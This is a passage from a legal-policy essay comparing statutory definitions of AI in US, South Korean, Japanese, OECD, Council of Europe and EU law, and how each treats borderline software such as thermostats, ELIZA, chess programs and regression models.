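Under these points, the memorandum doesn't cover the thermostat, because people wrote its only rule. It probably does cover the recommender, even if its counting is crude, because the suggestions come from data. The points also make "significant human oversight" irrelevant in practice, so an agency can't exempt a system from the memorandum by assigning someone to watch it.

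In effect, OMB replaced likeness to humans with a test of where a system's behaviour comes from. Agencies can apply this test much more easily, but it fits the statute awkwardly. Clause 3 names cognitive architectures, but some of these run entirely on rules that people wrote, and the memorandum would exclude them.

The new line can also separate tools that do the same job. Suppose one agency looks for benefit fraud with a checklist written by its staff, and another uses a model fitted to past cases. If the model's output is a principal basis for the agency's decisions, the memorandum presumes the model is "high-impact". The agency must then test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum places none of these duties on the agency using the checklist, even if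 the checklist leads to just as many false accusations.

The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, and it exempts the Department of Defense from listing its individual uses of AI. Congress wrote the definition partly to help that department keep track of its AI, but the definition now determines what other agencies have to list.

Borrowing a definition by its section number is also risky because the number can change. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by a congressman in June 2026, would add duties concerning more advanced AI to section 238. It would keep the five clauses but move them from subsection (g) to subsection (h). Every law that cites "section 238(g)" would then point to a different provision, unless Congress corrected the references or courts ignored the mismatch.

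### South Korea's two definitions

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines AI and AI systems separately. AI is "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", in the translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act's examples of these abilities are perception, learning, judgment, reasoning and language comprehension. An AI system is an "AI-based system" that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with various levels of autonomy and adaptability. This definition closely resembles the OECD's.

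The act needs both because it promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) include support for start-ups, data centres and AI clusters, while the main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36. The broad definition applies throughout the act, but the duties mostly concern certain kinds of AI system.

An AI system has to be "AI-based", so the comparison with humans remains part of the test even where duties apply. But it is hard to think of a program that would meet the rest of the definition and fail this comparison, because a program that infers a recommendation is already doing something like judgment.

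*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that "AI-based", "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning, and that the definition could cover statistical models in spreadsheets. ITIF would limit the definition to machine learning "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". This would exclude the thermostat, but it might also exclude a loan-scoring model if the bank using it can read every weight, although loan assessment is one of the uses that worried Korean legislators. If it is enough that the user does not know the parameters, the definition would still cover most commercial machine learning.

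As in the EU, the duties that apply to a system depend on its category. The shop's recommender is probably an AI system under Korean law, but it belongs to no regulated category. Generative AI is a regulated category, and Eichen explains the duties it carries in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company that offers a generative service must tell users in advance that it uses AI, and must label the output. Deepfakes always need a notice that people can see or hear. For other output, an invisible watermark can be enough if the user has received one readable notice. Companies do not have to disclose what is already obvious.

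The act imposes heavier duties for high-impact AI. It lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of pupils, and the government can add more by decree. Developers and the companies that use their systems to serve customers must plan for risks, protect users, ensure human supervision, keep records and explain the system's results as far as technically feasible. Each does the work for the stages it controls. The act sets separate safety duties for the largest models, which it identifies partly by training compute.

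Under the science ministry's guidelines, a company deciding whether a system in a listed area is high-impact must also consider whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. For many uses, the answer depends partly on human review. The system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority examines the output and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to qualify if the reviewer approves the output without properly examining it.

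Korea also considers "significant human oversight", but as one factor in assessing risk rather than as part of the definition of AI. That seems better, because regulators can at least examine how, for example, a bank's loan officers treat the scores they receive. But it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how carefully their staff check the scores.

### The Korean act in its first year

In 2026, companies have mostly asked about the act's categories. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports that the science ministry's help desk, which opened the day the law took effect, handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks. Labelling accounted for 51% of the questions, and whether something was high-impact for 19.6%. These figures do not show how many companies asked whether their software was AI at all. Some of the remaining questions may have been about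 this, since the ministry's casebook has a section on who and what the act covers.

The act might reach as far as video games. In May 2025 the Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2025) reported that the National Assembly's research service thought a game made with generative AI was probably an "AI product", whose provider would have to notify players and label content. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the ministry's final guidelines limit the transparency duty to "AI deployers" and exclude "users". A studio that uses an image generator only to draw its scenery may now be able to argue that it is a user, whether or not the generator resembles a human artist.

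Businesses and civil society groups object to the high-impact category for different reasons. Lee (2026) says in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the category is still unclear, and cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* reports that critics of the draft decree thought the category too narrow because it left out surveillance AI. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry, but Eichen notes that the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

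There has been little pressure to test any of this in a dispute. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry is generally not imposing fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, reports that investigations are also mostly on hold, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry has meanwhile begun an early review of the act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. So the first year offers more evidence of what confuses companies than of how a Korean judge would read "human intellectual abilities".

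Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 similarly defines AI-related technology as technology needed to substitute artificially for the human intellectual abilities of cognition, reasoning and judgment. The definition also covers systems that use such technology to process information. Businesses must cooperate with government policy on AI, and the government can investigate harmful cases and issue guidance. But the act sets no fines and has no list of high-risk systems with special duties. Its vague wording therefore does little harm, since a company that wrongly concludes that its software is not AI risks little under the act.

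### Is likeness to humans a good criterion?

One advantage of definitions that compare machines with people is that they last, because they can cover systems their drafters did not foresee. The OECD had to revise its 2019 definition, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content, but section 238(g) needed no such change. Large language models seem to fit several of that section's clauses, since they learn from data, communicate and run on neural networks, though Dalton wonders whether they fit the definition well.

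Lay readers can also apply the comparison in easy cases. A judge needs no expert witness to see that a program that reads job applications and picks candidates is doing a personnel officer's work. This matters because the law has long surrounded human judgment with safeguards, such as duties to give reasons and rights of appeal, which may fail when a machine takes over. Japan's word "substitute" fits this concern well. But the concern is about the decision, so it applies just as much when a simple checklist replaces the officer. A legislature that shares it could regulate the replacement of human judgment directly, without asking whether the software is intelligent.

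The comparison works much less well in borderline cases. Read literally, South Korea's definition covers pocket calculators, as does Minsky's description of AI. Under the Senate's abandoned sliding scale, likeness was at least a matter of degree, but somebody would still have had to choose a cutoff, since a company either owes a duty or doesn't.

The AI effect also makes the standard unstable. A court that followed ordinary usage might stop regarding translation as a sign of human-like understanding once machines did it well. South Korea's definition reduces this risk by listing examples of human abilities, but the list is open-ended and courts can still change their minds about what counts as "reasoning" or "judgment".

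Machines whose abilities are unlike people's are harder to classify. For example, a program at a waterworks might adjust the chlorine every second, using patterns it has found in readings from hundreds of sensors. No person has ever done the job that way, and a mistake could poison a town. A Korean court would probably still call this "learning" and "judgment", since the act lists drinking water. But if those words are read broadly enough to include the program, they may also include an ordinary controller that follows an engineer's formula. A narrower reading could exclude a dangerous machine merely because it doesn't work like a mind.

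In 2020, Congress moved away from comparison with humans in its AI initiative act. The act took most of its wording from the OECD and defines AI by what a system does with its inputs. Nathan Walker, in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, approves of the act's removal of phrases about acting like a human.

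## The OECD definition and the laws that copied it

The OECD definition that Congress borrowed in 2020 describes a machine producing outputs that serve an objective. Apart from the name "AI system", it never refers to intelligence or to people's minds. The OECD revised the definition on 8 November 2023, but by then several governments had adopted the older version, and both are now in use.

### The two texts

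Both versions define an AI system as a "machine-based system". They differ in almost everything that follows.

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
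| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD's explanatory memorandum on the new text, published in March 2024, explains that an objective can be implicit in a system's rules or in its training data. For example, a driving program might have a rule to stop at red lights, without any statement that the aim is to obey the law and avoid accidents. A chatbot's developers train it to imitate good answers, but they never write down everything that makes an answer good.

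Critics dislike the phrase "implicit objectives". The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who analyses the revised text in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, asks what an implicit objective is supposed to be. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that the distinction between explicit and implicit objectives makes no sense. The memorandum does give it a meaning, but one so broad that it excludes almost nothing, since even a pocket calculator has the implicit objective of getting sums right.

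The removal of "human-defined" matters more to both Floridi and Mitchell. Floridi calls it a mistake, because the phrase made clear that people set a system's goals and are to blame when something goes wrong. Mitchell objects that the new text leaves out the developers and gives AI "a kind of mystique". Weitzel has the opposite worry, that a law limited to human-defined objectives would no longer apply to a system that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own goals. He thinks "implicit" doesn't help, because an implicit goal is one that an explicit goal implies. He prefers the wording of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute, which says "a given set of objectives".

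Neither worry seems decisive. Other clauses of a law can determine who is responsible, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OECD's statement that its definition "intentionally does not address" liability. The 2019 text covers any system that *can* produce its outputs for human-defined objectives, and an escaped system doesn't lose that ability by pursuing other objectives. The memorandum's account of "implicit" also seems to include goals that a system picks up in training, whether or not its developers wanted them.

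The change to the list of outputs is easier to defend. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the revision was meant to keep the definition accurate as technology developed, including generative AI. Adding "content" makes it clear that the definition covers image generators. Adding "such as" may matter more in the long run, because it turns a closed list of three outputs into a list of examples, so the definition can also cover new kinds of output.

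Neither version sets a minimum level of autonomy, which the memorandum describes as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. A low minimum would exclude very little. In Weitzel's example, a user chooses a picture of a dog, and a program fills the screen with it by setting the colour of more than two million pixels without supervision. Weitzel suggests that a law for a specific field should name the decision it covers, as in "autonomy over termination" for employment.

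Adaptiveness is optional too. The memorandum's examples include speech recognition that adjusts to a user's voice. But the OECD notes that a model's parameters, the numbers set in training, usually stay fixed once the system is in use. If adaptiveness were required, the definition would leave out many of the systems lawmakers most want to cover.

### Does "infer" bring intelligence back?

The OECD's definition is based on an idea of intelligence that it doesn't state. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. They traced most official definitions of AI systems to the OECD, and the OECD's own definition to Russell and Norvig's textbook. A 2019 background document treats "AI system" and "intelligent agent" as the same thing. It describes sensors that take in information, an "operational logic" that turns the information into an output,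 and actuators that act on that output. People can serve as the sensors or the actuators, so a program that only calculates a score can qualify as an AI system if a clerk acts on the result.

The OECD's 2019 definition kept the idea of an agent but dropped the requirement that it be rational. An AI system only has to produce outputs for an objective, however badly. This is an improvement for safety law, because the definition covers a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. But without a standard of performance, it also covers a thermostat, which makes decisions about the heating for an objective that the occupant has set.

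Whether the 2023 text covers the thermostat depends on the word "infers". In ordinary English, to infer is to reach a conclusion by reasoning. Mitchell fears readers will think "If something can infer, then surely it can think". A court that took the word in its ordinary sense would have to decide whether machines reason, a question the rest of the definition avoids.

Weitzel argues that the word "infer" fails on either reading. If inferring requires a conscious experience of reasoning, there is no evidence that any machine does it, so the definition covers nothing. If it doesn't, the word covers a program that converts cups to litres, because the program derives new information (the litres) from old information (the cups) using a model (0.24 litres to the cup). It also covers a sundial, which derives the hour from the angle of the sun.

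The definition can be read to exclude a sundial, because it requires a system to infer *how to generate* outputs. A spam filter works out from examples how to recognise spam, whereas a sundial's maker worked out how it would tell the time. The memorandum partly supports this reading, since it says that the phrase also refers to the phase in which developers build a system and derive a model from data. Without that extension, the definition would exclude many trained models, which have finished learning by the time anyone uses them.

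But the OECD doesn't limit its definition to systems that learn. Its web page on the revision lists "knowledge-based approaches" next to machine learning. In a knowledge-based system, people write down facts and rules, and the program derives conclusions from them. If the program is told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it can conclude that A is bigger than C. Engineers call this inference as well. Yet people wrote the rule this program applies, as they did for the cup converter, so it is hard to include this program and exclude the converter.

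The OECD's use of the word "model" makes it harder to distinguish AI from ordinary software. In 2019 the OECD used the word to mean a representation of the system's environment. Sun and colleagues show that by 2024 it also included "various kinds of input-output functions", partly because some modern systems contain no representation of their environment. A cup converter is an input-output function too. So "infer", in the engineers' sense, restores little of the idea of intelligence to the definition. At most it requires some learning or logical deduction, and the text doesn't specify how much of either is enough.

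### The copies

Of the hundred official definitions in Weitzel's survey, 31 refer to inference or reasoning. Australia, Chile and Peru used the OECD's 2019 language about objectives. The EU's AI Act uses the 2023 language, as do Colorado and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Drafters adjusted the wording in four other texts.

| Text | Type of system | Objectives | Verb | Does it name content? |
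|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI initiative act, 2020 | machine-based | human-defined | "make" | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | engineered | human-defined | "generates" | Yes |
| NIST framework, 2023 | engineered or machine-based | any given set | "generate" | No, but its list is open |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | machine-based | explicit or implicit | "infers" how to generate | Yes |

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) contains the definition from the 2020 act, which Congress has not updated. It follows the OECD's words with three steps: AI systems perceive their surroundings, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use "model inference" to arrive at options. These steps also come from the OECD, which described them in a longer version of its 2019 text, so inference was part of its account before 2023. But the OECD also allowed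 people to build the model manually, and Congress left that out.

If a system has to take all three steps, the thermostat is not AI under the American statute, because it builds no model of the room. A program whose model people wrote by hand may not be AI either. But this reading may be too narrow, because the statute defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence", which suggests that Congress thought some AI does not learn.

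The act mainly organises research, through bodies such as an advisory committee and a network of institutes, so it rarely matters much whether a borderline system counts as AI. But its definition has spread to other documents, including six executive orders that Presidents Biden and Trump issued between 2023 and 2025, according to Nathan Walker in Cavello and colleagues' handbook.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international technical standard on AI terminology, listed "content" as an output more than a year before the OECD did. (Floridi quotes its definition under the number of another standard, 23894.) ISO/IEC 22989 also refers to an "engineered system", where the OECD refers to a machine-based one. Christine Custis, another contributor to the handbook, thinks this might better capture the people who form part of a system, such as those who label its training data. Weitzel points out that almost anything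 people manufacture on purpose is engineered.

In January 2023, NIST combined the ISO and OECD texts and dropped "human-defined", ten months before the OECD did. Its version is probably the broadest of the four. It requires neither inference nor the three steps in the American statute, so the thermostat qualifies. Organisations use NIST's framework voluntarily, so the main risk is that they apply its risk checks to simple devices that don't need them.

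The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. It took over the OECD's revised text almost word for word. One of the few differences is that outputs "may" influence environments, where the OECD has "can" (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), but this is unlikely to matter. The official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024) makes a larger change by contrasting AI systems with simpler traditional software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The OECD counts knowledge-based systems as AI, and people may have written all the rules of such a system, so the same words seem to have a narrower meaning in the convention.

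The commentary is not an authoritative interpretation. The convention mostly obliges governments, not companies. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how. According to the commentary, the definition has to be read together with provisions that focus on systems that could interfere with those values, so the convention has little bearing on a harmless program even if it counts as AI.

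### Did Brussels and Washington agree?

Floridi saw these similarities as evidence of progress. In a December 2023 article, he compared the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act with Biden's executive order of October 2023, which borrowed the definition in the 2020 act. Both described AI as an artefact that produces outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influences its environment. Floridi considered the shared phrase the core of a "Brussels-Washington consensus" that AI is something people design and deploy, and that they deserve the praise or blame for what it does.

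Floridi criticised the American text for omitting "content" from its list of outputs, and argued that, strictly speaking, the order did not cover much of generative AI. But elsewhere the order defines generative AI as a "class of AI models", which weakens this objection because it shows that the drafters regarded generative AI as AI. The 2020 act has no such clause.

The consensus on wording didn't last. The EU's legislators had already begun to rewrite the Commission's text when Floridi published, and the final AI Act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead of "human-defined" ones, like the revised OECD text that Floridi had criticised. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but the 2020 act still contains "human-defined", the phrase that Floridi valued most. Floridi later contrasted the EU and US approaches in a talk titled *Two approaches to AI regulation: ISO+US vs EU+OECD*,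 although the two definitions still have the same general form.

Floridi also proposed his own definition, which keeps the human-defined objectives and adds that the system can "learn from data, improve its own behaviour, and influence people and environments". If a system must meet every part of this definition, it could exclude a loan model that no longer changes, as Wang's definition of intelligence does.

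### A weather forecast and a chatbot from the 1960s

Mitchell tests the revised OECD text on two kinds of software. One is a traditional weather forecasting system, which takes in measurements of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and uses equations from physics to predict the weather. The forecasts influence the physical world because farmers use them to decide when to plant. Mitchell notes that such a system fits the definition, although people don't generally consider it AI.

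ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for keywords in what the user typed and followed hand-written rules to turn the user's statements into questions. Most histories of AI include it. Mitchell argues that rule-based programs like ELIZA fall outside the definition because they do not infer anything, in either the ordinary or the technical sense, and says the same of the translation program SYSTRAN and the chess computer Deep Blue.

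These results depend on what "infers" means. If it only means computing an output from an input, both the forecasting system and ELIZA are AI systems. If it means working out from data how to produce outputs, ELIZA is not one, and the forecasting system probably isn't either, since scientists supplied its equations. Mitchell's classification, which counts the forecasting system as AI but not ELIZA, makes most sense if "infers" means deriving new information about the world. The forecasting system derives tomorrow's temperature, while ELIZA only rearranges the user's words. The definition leaves readers to choose between these meanings, which is a stronger argument against it than either example alone.

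The OECD explicitly includes knowledge-based approaches, and the memorandum's examples of systems with explicit objectives include game-playing programs, so the definition seems to cover a rule-based program like Deep Blue. Whether it covers ELIZA is less certain, because ELIZA's script consisted of patterns for rewriting sentences, with hardly any knowledge to reason from. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would have good reason to cover a modern ELIZA, since users could mistake it for a person whatever technique it used.

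The memorandum weakens the OECD's position on weather forecasting. It quotes ISO's definition of a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system or process, and the equations of the atmosphere fit that description. Returning to the 2019 text would not help, because a forecasting system makes predictions for human-defined objectives, and ELIZA's replies are content, which that text doesn't mention.

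*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar complaint about breadth, arguing that recent proposals for AI regulation use definitions that affect techniques which are not AI, sometimes even work in mathematics, statistics and engineering. It proposes a framework for scoring how suitable a definition is for regulation. How much the breadth matters depends on the law. A weather forecast would attract little attention under the Council of Europe's convention, because it hardly threatens anyone's rights. But if a law required organizations to register every AI system, a meteorological office would have to register software it has used for decades.

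Mitchell also criticises the text for omitting training data, which developers often take from people's work at the expense of their rights. According to the memorandum, "input" includes the data used to build a system as well as whatever a user types in later, though few readers would guess that from the definition. Still, a scope definition only has to identify the systems that a law covers. A legislature can protect the people whose work went into a model by imposing duties about data in another clause. Mentioning training data in the definition might also exclude systems that have none.

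### The case for a single text

The best argument for copying the OECD definition is that a shared definition is practical for companies and regulators. A company that sells the same software in twenty countries would prefer to ask only once whether it is an AI system, and regulators can compare findings more easily if they use the same term for the same products. The Council of Europe cites harmonisation as one reason it adopted the OECD's wording. The Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD definition in comments on a Korean bill in 2023. Walker wants Congress to bring the 2020 act into line with the newer text.

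Sun and colleagues conclude that convergence on the OECD's terms has brought some international harmony but has also spread the ambiguities in those terms. The OECD could leave its definition vague because its recommendation is not binding. In its memorandum, the OECD warns that users may need additional criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context, and a legislature that copies only the definition does not supply those criteria.

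Laws that use the same wording can also produce different results. Suppose a company sells a program that assesses benefit claims by drawing conclusions from several thousand rules, all written by its staff. The program appears to be AI under the OECD's account of knowledge-based systems but traditional software under the Council of Europe's commentary. The company would have to check twice whether its program counts as AI. Governments could avoid some of these differences by agreeing on worked examples as well as wording. The European Commission has published examples, but only for the EU's own act.

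## The EU AI Act: from a list of techniques to a test of inference

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD, but it attaches bans, duties and fines to the definition. The first draft, in 2021, defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The EU's institutions argued for more than two years before they settled on a general test based on the capability to infer.

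### The annex of techniques

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed that software would count as an AI system if it met two conditions. It had to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from an annex with three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning
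- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, whose knowledge comes from human specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

Such a list is easy to apply but soon goes out of date, so the proposal gave the Commission the power to amend it.

The third entry, which included statistical approaches and search methods, caused most of the problems. An ice-cream shop uses a statistical approach when it fits a straight line to last summer's sales to decide how much to order, and any program that finds the shortest route between two addresses uses a search method. Critics complained that the annex classified ordinary software as AI, which fits Schuett's finding that existing definitions were over-inclusive.

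National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union, wanted a narrower text with clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software. In December 2022 they agreed on one that dropped the annex, including its statistical methods. A system would count as AI only if it inferred how to achieve its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The governments chose the verb "infers" almost a year before the OECD adopted it.

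Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had opposed narrowing the definition while the governments were still negotiating. She made her case in a March 2022 *Wired* essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. According to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she objected to calls to cover only "complex" machine learning, or reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, because this could leave systems without oversight. For example, a benefits office could escape the law by replacing a complex model with a crude formula, even though the people it wrongly refused would be no better off.

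Bryson also warned that too broad a definition might push companies and governments towards "the second-best system. Or third." Both worries arise because, if duties depend on how developers build a system, some will choose their technique to avoid those duties.

The European Parliament went in the opposite direction from the Council. Its June 2023 text covered any machine-based system that operated with varying levels of autonomy and could generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. It named no techniques and did not require inference. In *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, Trincado Castán (2024) describes the debate between the institutions and points out that the choice of definition had economic and technological implications as well as legal ones.

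The final text, which became law in 2024, is a compromise. Like the Parliament's version, Article 3(1) names no techniques, but it keeps the Council's verb, "infer". Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, names the Council's two groups of techniques, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, as those that make inference possible. It leaves out statistics. It also says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it.

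The governments got most of the narrowing they wanted, but outside the definition itself, where it has less legal force. Bryson, who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, supports the result and calls the Act a "rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025).

### Seven elements, and the one that matters

The compromise did not settle how much statistics a program can contain before it becomes AI. Two German members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, asked the Commission a version of this question in November 2024. Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) reports that they waited months for an answer, which left many questions open. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the Commission had meanwhile asked the public which programs should count as "simpler traditional software". The Commission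 published its guidelines in February 2025 and the final version in July.

The European Commission's guidelines divide the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to a tax calculator that multiplies the income the user enters by the official rates.

| Element | The Commission's explanation | The tax calculator |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based" | It runs on hardware and software, which can include quantum computers and even biological systems that compute. | Meets it |
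| "varying levels of autonomy" | It has some independence from people. Producing an output by itself from typed input is enough. | Meets it |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | It may learn while in use, but does not have to. | Does not adapt, and need not |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers coded its goals, or one can deduce them from its behaviour. | Meets it: the goal is the correct tax |
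| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built it with techniques that learn from data or reason from encoded knowledge. | Fails: people wrote the formula |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | These are the main categories of output. | Meets it if the tax office sends out the result as a bill |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its outputs affect objects, data or other software. | Meets it: the bill changes the taxpayer's account |

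The tax calculator fails only one element of the definition. In *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* (2025), the lawyer Steffen Groß gets similar results for other conventional software. Examples include a heating controller that keeps comparing the actual temperature with the target, a motion sensor that triggers a robot's movements, and a scripted opponent in a video game. The controller pursues a goal, and the other two influence a physical or virtual environment.

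Groß also reads "varying levels of autonomy" as including no autonomy at all. The Commission disagrees and requires "some reasonable degree of independence", but this excludes little except tools that a person operates by hand throughout. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* describes the words "varying" and "may" as piling "vagueness on top of vagueness".

The distinction between AI and other software therefore depends almost entirely on inference, which the Commission calls the "key, indispensable condition". Recital 12 divides inference into the process of obtaining outputs from inputs, which the tax calculator also carries out, and the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, which the calculator lacks.

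Like the OECD, the Commission links this second part mainly to the phase in which developers build a system, so a spam filter that has stopped learning is still an AI system. An inspector therefore can't always tell from a program's behaviour whether the Act covers it. For example, two programs could multiply the same numbers by the same weights, but if one program's weights came from data and an expert chose the other's, only the first might be AI.

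Systems that reason from knowledge are harder to classify. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although doctors supplied the knowledge and the programs learned nothing from data. Yet the recital excludes systems that run on rules written solely by people. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether a program combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. A diagnostic program might link a symptom to an infection and the infection to a drug, while the tax calculator only applies a formula. But a tax program with hundreds of interacting deductions also combines its rules, so the difference is one of degree.

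The Commission doesn't apply it consistently either. The guidelines later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic programs the Commission counts as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) also finds the treatment of such approaches unclear. The Act is clear, though, that an AI system doesn't have to learn, since the Act has separate data rules for high-risk systems developed without training a model.

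### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines exclude four groups of software. The easiest exclusion to accept is basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. The Commission's examples include ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and a sales dashboard that shows totals, regional averages and trends over time. The dashboard is excluded because it only presents the data and doesn't recommend which products to promote. If it also extended the trend line into next month, it would be making a prediction, and it is less clear whether the Commission would still exclude it.

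Another group is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions when an exact answer would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax. The program searches several moves ahead, on the assumption that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. It scores the resulting positions by criteria that programmers supplied, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, and plays the move whose worst outcome scores highest.

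The Commission excludes this program because it needs no "prior learning from data". The Commission adds that heuristic methods may lack the "adaptability and generalization" of systems that learn from experience. This reasoning is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, in which skill at one task is little evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue worked in broadly the same way as this program, so it would presumably not be an AI system in the EU.

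In *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2025) describes a program at the other extreme, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. It started with a neural network that had no training in the board game Go, played against itself, and soon became better than a world champion. It clearly learned, so it is an AI system under the guidelines, even though it also searches through possible moves.

The exclusion of the chess program is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. A few pages earlier, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI, and minimax is a search method that uses knowledge from human experts. In an annex added to the Act in 2026, the EU's legislators also grouped AI systems based on search and optimisation with expert systems. The annex only classifies systems that already meet the definition, so it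 doesn't prove that every search program is AI. But the category would be odd if no ordinary search program could belong to it.

Some heuristic programs affect people more than a chess program does. A hospital might use one to assign shifts, with a rule that gives the worst shifts to nurses who have often been ill. The Act lists allocating work according to individual behaviour as a high-risk use. But if the Commission's reasoning about chess programs also covers this one, the high-risk duties do not apply to the hospital or its supplier.

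The exclusion of simple prediction systems covers, for example, programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or a shop's demand as its average daily sales. Excluding these programs is harmless, but the rule behind the exclusion is strange because it covers every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning.

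Suppose a city buys a neural network to predict which parents will neglect their children, and it proves no more accurate than a basic rule. A literal reading of the guidelines would exclude the network from the Act because it performs poorly, even though poor performance is a reason to supervise it more closely. The supplier would also have to build a simpler system for comparison before it knew whether the law applied, and new data could change the answer. The Commission probably had only trivial programs in mind, but its wording covers much more. The civil liberties group ICCL calls performance an "excuse" for placing AI techniques out of scope.

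### Models that can infer but are not AI

The remaining group, systems for "improving mathematical optimization", has caused the most confusion. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve, speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of inputs. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. A school could use logistic regression to estimate how likely a pupil is to drop out, based on absences and marks, with weights that a computer has fitted to the records of earlier pupils.

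The Commission accepts that such models "have the capacity to infer" but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. This contradicts Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The claim also contradicts the Commission's description of basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, because a regression model learns its weights from data.

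The Commission's best defence is that inference comes in degrees. It writes that some systems infer only "in a narrow manner", because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. But it doesn't specify how much capacity is enough. If "adjust" means changing behaviour while in use, the defence also makes adaptiveness a requirement, although the Commission says elsewhere that it is optional.

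ICCL reads paragraph 42 more narrowly. It thinks the paragraph excludes regression only when people use it to improve optimisation, and that the Act covers the same method when it helps to decide who gets public benefits. The Commission's examples support this reading. One is a weather forecasting system that still relies on equations from physics but uses machine learning to approximate clouds and turbulence more quickly. Another predicts traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate bandwidth. Both use machine learning to make a technical process more efficient, not to make decisions about people.

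ICCL also relies on a later paragraph, in which the Commission contrasts improvements to a system's computational performance with adjustments to its "decision making models in an intelligent way". A model that scores benefit claimants would fall into the second category. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the word "intelligent", which Article 3(1) avoids and the Commission doesn't define.

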